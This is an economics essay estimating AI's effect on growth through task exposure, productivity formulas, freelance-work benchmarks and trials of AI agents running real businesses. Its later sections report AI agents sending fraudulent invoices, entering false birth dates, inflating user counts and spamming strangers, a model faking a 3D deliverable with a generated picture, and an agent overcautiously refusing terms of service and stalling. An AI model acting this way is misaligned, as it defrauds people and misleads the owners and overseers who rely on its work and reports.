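American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, as Conversable Economist notes. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. These inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%, in which case AI might be the next one needed to sustain it.

The American record covers only about 150 years in one country. The economic historian Angus Maddison compiled widely used estimates of world output over a much longer period. The early figures involve a lot of guesswork, but the overall acceleration in output is far too large to be an error.

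| Period | Yearly growth of world output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 220 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 23 years |

World output grew more than fiftyfold between 1820 and 2001. At the rate of the three centuries before 1820, it would not have doubled until about 2040. A century and a half of steady American growth is therefore weak evidence that growth can't speed up again.

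Projecting the acceleration forward has also failed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams generalized from the doubling rate of coal production to a law of accelerating progress. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. World growth has been slower since 1973 than in the quarter century before.

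Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, concludes that general purpose technologies usually transform societies very gradually, but he makes an exception for AI that replaces human labour in most kinds of work, which he compares to the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the most important part of the Industrial Revolution was a new method of invention, and an IMF magazine article (2025) describes AI as a new method of invention too. If the comparison holds, growth could rise to a permanently higher rate, as it did in Britain, though the change there was slow. Output per worker grew by 0.31% a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 0.92% a year over the next three decades, so growth tripled only about 60 years after Watt's steam engine patent.

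## Which sectors are exposed, judged by their tasks

To predict which industries AI will change first, economists split each occupation into its tasks and ask which of them AI could do. The history of steam engines and electric motors is little help for this because those machines replaced muscle power. The task exposure of a job or sector is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially. Most estimates of how much AI will add to GDP also use task exposure, and two sets of economists who used the same formula got answers that differed by a factor of ten.

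### How economists rate a job

Most American studies start from O*NET, a government database that lists the tasks of more than 800 occupations, and have people or an AI model rate each task. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published widely used ratings for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. A task scores 1 if an LLM alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the same speedup would require extra software built around the LLM, and 0 otherwise.

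Suppose a bookkeeper spends 40% of the week on tasks that score 1, another 40% on tasks that score 0.5, and the rest on tasks that score 0. The job's exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 60%.

Researchers rate a sector by averaging exposure over its workers, and the result depends on how they weight each worker. A clinic might have ten clerks who earn $40,000 each and have jobs that are 80% exposed, and one surgeon who earns $400,000 and has a job that is 10% exposed. The clinic is 74% exposed if every worker counts equally, but 45% exposed if workers are weighted by pay. The equal-weight figure is better for estimating how many people AI will affect, and the pay-weighted figure is better for estimating how much money an AI business could make there.

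A task that scores 1 may still need a person, who does it in half the time. A job's average score also doesn't show whether an AI can combine the tasks into a finished project. The Remote Labor Index tests this with real freelance work.

The early ratings disagree widely. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) compares three of them. Eloundou's scores put about 20% of GDP in exposed tasks, and Gmyrek and colleagues used a similar method to find 18.5% of tasks exposed in advanced countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, and got about 60% for the United States and 68% for Britain. Nearly every job requires abilities such as reading comprehension, so this method can be expected to give higher figures.

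Newer ratings are higher and include physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do tasks that take up 34% of American working hours, mostly in limited settings, and that about 80% of working hours are exposed to robots, LLMs or both. This implies that at least 46% are exposed to LLMs, more than twice the early figure, although the definitions differ.

### What people actually use AI for

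Ratings like these have misled people before. The economist Alan Blinder and colleagues judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to moving overseas, and ten years later employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily. Records of what people do with AI are a useful check on such ratings.

The Anthropic Economic Index reports match anonymised conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed usage from November 2025. The sample held a million consumer conversations and a million requests from businesses' own software, according to the news site iAfrica. Ten tasks made up nearly a quarter of the consumer conversations and almost a third of the business requests, and many of these involved writing or changing code. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that computer and mathematical jobs accounted for roughly 30% of Claude's use but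 only 4% of American employment.

In a separate study of the labour market, Anthropic combined usage data with Eloundou's ratings into a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if an LLM could in theory speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. In computer and mathematical jobs, 94% of the work is exposed by Eloundou's ratings, but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, have no observed exposure.

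Of the tasks that people used Claude for, 97% were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, but these early ratings are a much poorer guide to how soon people will use AI. Authorising a repeat prescription scores 1, for example, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it. The law may require a doctor's approval, or the pharmacy's software may not accept anything else. Exposure ratings also explained only about half of the variation in AI use between workers in a representative survey by Bick and colleagues, which the investment firm Apollo (2026) summarises.

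The data cover only Claude's users, who aren't typical. Anthropic also sells AI, so it benefits if AI looks useful. But when it surveyed about 9,700 regular users, their estimates of the share of their work that AI could do were higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical ratings, so the true share may well lie between the two.

In 2022, the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47% more than those with none, so an AI business that takes over their tasks has more pay to compete for than one would expect from the number of jobs, but it will also need more computing. The June report found that work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much text, counting Claude's internal reasoning, as those from the worst-paid third. They also took about one and a half times as many exchanges with the user, so the AI was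 not yet doing the best-paid work alone.

### Ten sectors compared

The GDP shares in this table are rough, recent US figures, and some sectors overlap. The exposure figures come from Anthropic's published studies where available, and the rest are judgements about the tasks.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Exposure | Main limit on fast income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | Very high: 94% by rating, 33% in use | People's time to check the work, then demand |
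| Design and media | 4% | High for text, images and editing, low for live performance | Saturated demand, since audiences have limited time |
| Customer support | 0.5% | Very high: second only to programming in use | A small market with falling prices |
| Finance | 7–8% | High: analysts are among the most exposed workers | Trust, licences and liability for losses |
| Legal and professional services | 8% | High for documents, low for court appearances | Licences and liability |
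| Education | 5%, with public schools | Mixed: AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom | Trust and school budgets |
| Health care | 8% | Mixed: high for paperwork, low for nursing | Licences, liability and physical care |
| Drug development | Under 1% | High for data analysis, low for laboratory work | Clinical trials |
| Manufacturing | 10% | High for robots in controlled settings | Cost of robots and new plant |
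| Construction | 4–5% | High for plans and paperwork, low on site | Physical work on sites that are all different |

Software is the most exposed sector. Its main limit is that AI agents can write programs faster than people can review them, and Anthropic's staff have already run into it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, but even the non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

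Customer support is a large market for a single business but a small part of the US economy. American customer service staff earn roughly $150 billion a year in total, so a new AI firm that captured 1% of that would have annual sales of $1.5 billion. But if AI did all of the work for free, the economy would make a one-time saving of only about 0.5% of GDP.

Much of the work in law, finance and medicine consists of reading and writing documents, so an AI could do it from a data centre. But a licensed person often has to sign the result and answer for mistakes. An AI business can get round this by selling to law firms and hospitals instead of competing with them, but then it grows only as fast as they are willing to change. Clients also have to trust the adviser. Anthropic asked its users which tasks AI would never be able to do, and those with at least 15 years' experience were especially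 likely to mention building trust and managing people.

Scientists seem to use Claude mainly for a part of research that isn't the bottleneck. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 34% of their sessions, compared with an estimated 28% of their working time. The scientists rated having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. In drug development, gathering data means giving the drug to patients and waiting, often for years. A company can sell a promising molecule long before the trials end, but for much less, because most candidates fail.

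Automating manufacturing and construction depends on robots, which are still expensive. Anthropic finds that robots can do about three quarters of physical tasks but cost less than people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. Packing is one of the jobs where they can compete. Welding is harder to automate than it looks, because a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. Choi (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that a robot system that did all of this would cost about five times as much as the welder.

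If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, it will take 40 years for the share of tasks in which robots are cheaper than human workers to reach 10%. The $30,000 robot in Binder's model would require a much faster fall in price. That may happen, since mass production has quickly made other machines cheap. But a 20% price cut would raise that share from 0.3% to only 0.8%, so robots need to become several times cheaper before they make much difference.

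An AI business that wants to grow quickly will probably start with software, media or customer support, where it can deliver over the internet and needs no licence. Those three sectors make up about 6% of GDP. Health care, education, manufacturing and construction are together four times as large, but most of the obstacles to AI there are physical or legal. Finance and professional services may matter most to growth over the next few years, since they make up about 15% of GDP and do most of their work on computers.

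### How exposure becomes a growth estimate

To turn exposure into growth, economists usually rely on a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Suppose payroll work costs 1% of GDP and AI makes it 30% cheaper. The country can now produce everything it did before with 0.3% fewer workers and machines. If it uses the freed workers and machines elsewhere, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.3%. This calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which assumes competitive markets and holds exactly only for very small changes.

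Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses it to estimate what AI will add in ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his four inputs:

- Tasks that AI could do or speed up make up 20% of GDP.
- Using AI will pay in 23% of those tasks.
- Where firms use it, labour costs fall by 27%.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

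Multiplying the first two gives the share of the economy affected, 4.6%, and multiplying the other two gives the average cost saving, 14.4%. The productivity gain is 4.6% of 14.4%, or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early trials tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he puts the gain below 0.53%.

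Aghion and Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and get 6.8%. The last column of this table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and replaces his inputs with theirs, one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
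| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The exposed share makes the biggest difference, and Aghion and Bunel's choice of 60% is hard to defend. The figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated abilities. Aghion and Bunel treat it as a share of GDP by assuming that exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors, but Claude's usage data suggest that they are. However, the newer ratings of LLMs support a figure well above 20%.

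Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on the second input because they account for AI getting cheaper. Both figures come from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. At the prices of the time, computer vision would have been worth its cost in 23% of the tasks where it was technically possible. Acemoglu keeps that share fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%.

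Even 50% may be too low. Tadepalli's estimate that AI systems become 2.5 times as efficient each year implies that the computing needed for a piece of work falls by 60% a year. If costs fell by only 50% a year, the share would reach about 80%, and the ten-year gain would be nearly 11%. But cheaper computing doesn't shorten the months a firm may spend setting up a system and training its staff.

The estimates of labour savings come from early trials in which AI assisted people. Acemoglu averages a 40% gain for professional writing and analysis with a 14% gain for customer service. Aghion and Bunel add a trial in which programmers gained 56%, and they use 25% for customer service because the gain grew as staff got used to the tool. An agent that does a task from start to finish could save far more labour than an assistant. If the saving were 80% and Aghion and Bunel's other inputs stayed the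 same, the overall gain would double to about 14%.

Other economists have used versions of this method, which Haskel and Corrado call task accounting. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief predict in *Miracle or Myth?* that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The blogger adhikars11 (2026) reports in *AI Economics* an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year from the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses records of what people do with Claude. The estimates vary widely mostly because researchers make different guesses about AI, since the arithmetic hardly changes between studies.

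### What the formula leaves out

If AI could do every task and were always profitable to use, and labour costs fell to zero, the formula would give a productivity gain of 57%, because labour makes up 57% of costs. That is growth of 4.6% a year over ten years. It is the most the formula can give, so the formula can't produce explosive growth over a decade. In models where machines copy themselves, growth comes from building more and more machines, which TFP excludes by definition, so a low figure from Hulten's theorem isn't evidence against those models.

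The theorem also becomes inaccurate when the changes are large. With Acemoglu's inputs, it gives a gain of 0.66%, close to the 0.69% from a fuller calculation that assumes an elasticity of substitution of one half between tasks and lets workers move to other tasks. But if AI made tasks worth 30% of GDP 80% cheaper, the theorem would give a gain of 24% (30% × 80%), while the fuller calculation would give 44%, or 32% if workers couldn't move.

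Counting only a one-time cost saving also leaves out the later improvement in machines that drives growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. If AI cuts the cost of a task by 27% and the remaining cost then falls by 20% a year for ten years, the total saving is 92%, which would more than triple the task's contribution to productivity.

Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate covers only tasks that AI takes over from people or helps them do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that he also lists other ways AI could raise productivity, by improving the work that machines already do and by creating new tasks and products. If an AI discovered a drug for an untreatable disease, no existing task would become cheaper, so the formula would leave out the drug's value, even though the patent owner might earn billions. An AI business that invents things could therefore become very profitable in a sector with low task exposure.

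Firms may also gain more from rearranging work than from doing each task faster, as American factories did once every machine had its own motor. A task list drawn up before the change can't capture those gains. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it.

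Some of the omissions make the formula too optimistic. It assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over soon produce something else. Aghion and Bunel add that a few large companies control much of the data and computing that AI needs, and could use that control to keep new firms out. AI also helps people do without services they used to buy. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of users said they had saved money this way. The users are better off, but the sellers of those services have lost income.

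*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simple multiplication with a model that allows for large changes, extra investment, unemployment and improvements in AI. It presents three scenarios for 2030 without estimating how likely each one is.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
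| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Rise in TFP by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Rise in GDP by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

The modest scenario is only slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's office and professional work by 2030, and GDP is growing by 15% a year, half the rate that counts as explosive. Nearly one in five workers in those occupations is unemployed. GDP rises much more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

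## Tests of AI on paid digital work

Some tests give an AI a whole job that someone has already paid a professional to do, then compare the results. This is more direct than rating tasks. An early example from 2025 was SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI based on freelance software projects and the amounts clients paid for them. Later tests cover many more kinds of work.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

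The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding a few from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The professionals' prices totaled $143,991, or about $600 a project, though half the projects cost $200 or less. The average project took 29 hours. One of the longest, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours.

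The AI receives the written brief and the files the freelancer started from, and has to return finished work. Three human judges compare this work with the freelancer's. The AI passes a project if most of the judges think its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the AI passes.

The judges took 11 minutes on average, so they may have missed faults that a client would discover later. They agreed with one another 94% of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

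The index includes only projects that judges could assess in a web browser. This ruled out server programming, for example, and left a lot of video, design and 3D modelling. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us* that AI models are generally weaker at such work than at text. The automation rate may therefore be too low for remote work as a whole, although the index also leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client.

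### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, the best agent at launch, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Judges found poor quality in nearly half of the AI agents' work and missing parts in more than a third. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The agents did best at tasks such as sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts, which tend to be cheap. Manus's six successes were worth $1,720 in total, so their average price was a little under half the average for all projects.

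By February 2026 the best score had risen only to 4.2%. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score was initially published as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had assessed only 218 of the model's projects before the US government restricted access to it. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects.

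The organisers don't seem to have published any scores since July. The current rate is probably higher, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models.

Better models may account for only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first tests had one hour per project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a spending limit of $30. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more. A second AI also criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. The organisers haven't published new scores for the older models under these conditions, so it isn't clear how much these changes contributed. Chance also affects the scores. With 240 projects, a score of 15.8% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 21%.

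The best agents went from one success for every 39 failures to one for every five in a little over eight months. If that ratio improved by the same factor again, the automation rate would reach about 58% by March 2027. This is a crude projection from two data points, and the remaining projects may be harder.

### Checking the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted how strict it was until it passed about 3% of the work from four older agents, in line with the human judges. They then tried it on two newer models:

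| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them. But judging this work properly requires operating professional software, which current AI does badly. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, which anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed.

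Even if such a judge approved every acceptable piece of work by Opus 4.8, more than half of what it approved would be unacceptable. An AI business that relied on it would soon annoy its customers, so for now somebody has to pay for human checking.

### Longer jobs were no harder

METR measures AI progress by task length, which assumes that work that takes people longer is also harder for AI. This holds fairly well for programming. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate stayed level or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer. AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet it fails at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

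AI succeeded at too few projects to show exactly how success depends on project length. But METR's trend is clearly a poor guide to when AI will be able to do freelance design work. An AI business should choose jobs by type more than by length. Large jobs could be the most profitable, because the price usually rises with the hours a person would need.

### What an accepted job costs

A business has to pay for its AI's failures as well as its successes:

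cost per accepted job = cost per attempt / success rate + checking

At a success rate of 15.8%, getting one acceptable result takes 6.3 attempts on average. If Fable 5 used its full $150 limit every time, each accepted job would cost about $950, excluding the cost of checking the work, while the average project sold for about $600. The actual cost is lower because Fable 5 finished most projects without reaching the limit. To break even before checking costs, it would have to spend less than $95 per project on average.

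Someone has to check every attempt, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are good. The checking column shows the cost per accepted job if a person spends an hour on each attempt, at $50 an hour. The total cost per accepted job is that column plus one of the AI columns.

| Success rate | Attempts per accepted job | AI cost at $150 an attempt | AI cost at $15 an attempt | Checking at $50 an attempt |
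|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.8% | 6.3 | $949 | $95 | $316 |
| 50% | 2 | $300 | $30 | $100 |
| 90% | 1.1 | $167 | $17 | $56 |

At a 50% success rate, an accepted job costs $400 in total, even if the AI costs $150 an attempt, so the average project makes money. Cutting the AI's cost to a tenth while success stays at 15.8% lowers the total almost as far, to $411. More than three quarters of that is the cost of checking, so cutting the AI's cost further would hardly help. Projects that sell for $200 or less lose money at $150 an attempt, even with 90% success.

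Opus 4.8 succeeded about half as often as Fable 5, but its spending limit was $50 per attempt, so each accepted job cost at most $600 before checking. Checking each attempt for an hour adds another $600 per accepted job, which removes nearly all of its cost advantage over Fable 5.

Costs may soon fall tenfold. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. That comparison comes from the seller and uses a different test, and the savings may be smaller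 on 3D models and video.

The formula assumes the business can abandon a failed attempt, but a real business would already have promised the work to a client. It could hire a freelancer to redo the failures, and if the freelancer charges the full price of the job, the break-even point stays the same. Using AI pays only if an accepted job costs less than the freelancer would charge. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much AI would reduce the total cost of the 240 projects, but they leave out the cost of failed attempts, which makes AI look cheaper than it is.

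Once AI can do these jobs at a profit, the profit is large. At a 50% success rate and $15 an attempt, an accepted job costs $130 including checking, and it sells for $600. A business with $1,000 could complete seven or eight jobs and sell them for about $4,600, more than quadrupling its money with every batch. It would run out of customers long before it ran out of money. Rivals could do the same, and competition would push the price below $600.

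### Why AI scores much higher on GDPval

GPT-5.5, which passed 6.3% of the freelance projects, scored 84.9% on OpenAI's GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer or writing up an insurance investigation. The score is the share of tasks on which experts prefer the AI's work to a human professional's or rate the two as equal.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives GDPval scores of 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the newest GDPval scores OpenAI has published. Its July announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), instead lists results from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra either (EconoTimes, 2026).

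GDPval-AA rates models against one another, without a human professional for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is 254 points above GPT-5.5's, so its work should beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the later GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol and took roughly half as many steps per task.

Brand and Burnham use scores from February 2026 to compare GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, the company Mercor's test of professional work.

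| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them for the test | Experts wrote them for the test |
| Typical work | Design, video, audio, 3D models | Banking, consulting, corporate law | Research, reports, spreadsheets |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Method of judging | People compare AI and human work | AI checks a list of required facts | People compare AI and human work |
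| Best score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the different kinds of work they test. Most GDPval tasks produce a document or spreadsheet, and the instructions contain nearly everything the AI needs, apart from what it can look up online. Task length is a less likely explanation, because longer freelance projects were no harder for AI.

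The standards also differ. An AI can win on GDPval by writing a better report than one particular expert did, even if a customer would have rejected both. The judges in the freelance test also have to decide whether a client would accept the work. Nobody ordered or paid for the GDPval tasks, so the 84.9% score isn't the share of office work that an AI business could sell.

Even so, office work may be a better market than animation. The freelance projects paid just over $20 an hour, while Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than an average freelance project. But expensive work also has to be checked by people whose time is expensive. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes half an hour to check each attempt at a two-hour task. At 30% success, roughly the APEX-Agents score, checking costs $500 per accepted task, which leaves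 only $100 of the lawyer's usual $600 fee for the AI and any profit. At 85% success, checking costs $176.

### What the tests leave out

All three tests give the AI one set of instructions and judge one result. Real clients change their minds, or realise what they wanted only after seeing a draft. Working with them could hurt an AI that misunderstands vague requests, but it could also help, because an agent can make corrections within minutes at any hour. Some of the work that judges rejected may have needed only one more round of changes. Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring and project management because those jobs depend on contact with other people, so even a perfect score on their test wouldn't show that AI could do them. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do.

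The tests also end with the judges' verdict, whereas a business remains responsible for the work it sold. If one accepted job in fifty led to a $10,000 claim for damages, claims would add an average of $200 to the cost of each accepted job. At a 90% success rate and $15 an attempt, that would be more than the cost of the AI and the checking combined.

Finally, these tests don't require the AI to find work. The freelancers whose work is used in the Remote Labor Index had completed an average of 89 jobs on Upwork, so new clients could see their record. A new AI business has no record and must advertise, bid against established freelancers and persuade strangers to trust it. Developers have begun to test whether agents can do this by giving them real money and letting them look for their own customers.

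## Trials in which AI runs a business or trades with real money

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads AI at Microsoft, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on an online retail platform in a few months. The AI would have to design the products, deal with manufacturers and find customers through marketing, but people could approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the contracts. If "a few months" means six, the money would have to grow by 47% a month, doubling about every eight weeks.

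In July 2023 Suleyman thought an AI that could turn $100,000 into $1 million might be as little as two years away. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he was still watching for one in January 2026, when he specified that it must make the money legally. Nobody seems to have published an attempt at the full test, but several companies have tried smaller versions with real money.

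### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, ran the most careful of these trials. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each thought up and ran five businesses. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a website, a browser and email. All 15 lost money over the 77 hours they ran, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

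| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first because it did very little. Faisal reports that it spent an average of only $65 advertising each business, wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service, and asked people for help 21 times in a trial meant to run without human help. Andon Labs joked that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Leaving the money in the bank would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor guide to which would build the best company.

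Across its five businesses, Claude spent about $2.45 for every dollar of sales, mostly on advertising. Its sales included four reports that builders need for energy-code permits, for $316 in total, and two orders of same-day funeral programmes, for $338 in total. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertisements and prices would have brought in about $1,640, close to the $1,710 Claude spent, and the permit business would have made a profit of nearly $300. Andon Labs concludes that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. That seems fair for Claude, although with only 11 sales, the true share of people who buy after clicking could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3%.

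The rules made it harder to profit. Agents had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They were also forbidden to contact strangers who hadn't asked to hear from them, whereas a person selling permit reports would probably start by phoning local builders. Advertising was therefore the only quick way to reach buyers, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads. The 77 hours were also too short for a website to start ranking well in search results or for a satisfied builder to return with another project, but startup costs still counted in full.

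In the other direction, the losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

### Trials with fewer rules

Bottleneck Labs, another company that experiments with agents, let its agents contact anyone. In its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents, each using a different model, got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing. One agent emailed job seekers to sell them a CV-rewriting service, and a recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Andon Labs' ban on contacting strangers may therefore have prevented very few sales, at least if its agents would have written to people in the same way.

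Only 11 genuine visitors reached the seven agents' websites. At Claude's conversion rate of 1.7%, 11 visitors would produce about 0.2 sales, so the lack of revenue is almost no evidence of whether anyone wanted the products. Most of the agents also chose to pause for more than half of the trial, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

The agents spent $360 on their businesses and about $2,800 ($400 each) on computing. The average loss in Andon Labs' trial was $183 per business. If Andon Labs' agents used similar amounts of computing, their losses including that cost were about three times the published ones.

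In an earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent took over an iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to make it grow. Anti-bot checks stopped it from posting on websites such as Reddit, and login problems stopped it from buying advertisements. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, finally to zero, and finished with 66 users and no new revenue. A person could have removed several of these obstacles in a few minutes by logging in, so an owner who did that might get far better results.

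### Lawful income and fraud

Two of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents billed strangers for work that nobody had ordered. One, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350, and another, running on xAI's Grok 4.5, sent invoices totaling $81. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and cancelled the invoices. If everyone had paid, the Qwen agent would have multiplied its $300 more than fortyfold in three days and appeared very successful. A report that an AI made money quickly is therefore of little use unless it includes what the customers received.

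Besides being a crime, fraud is a poor way to compound money, because victims and banks can reverse the payments and the payment company can close the account. It also adds nothing to GDP, since it only moves money from one person to another.

Other agents were dishonest in smaller ways. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. The agent in the earlier iPhone app trial spent $99.50 on a service that supplies testers, to make its user numbers look better. Somebody has to watch an agent because its owner is responsible for what it does, and that person's time isn't included in the costs of any of these trials.

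### Shops where people do the physical work

Agents have done better when customers were already nearby. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, said that Claude owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude could search the web, set prices and chat with customers. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling them metal cubes for much less than it had paid.

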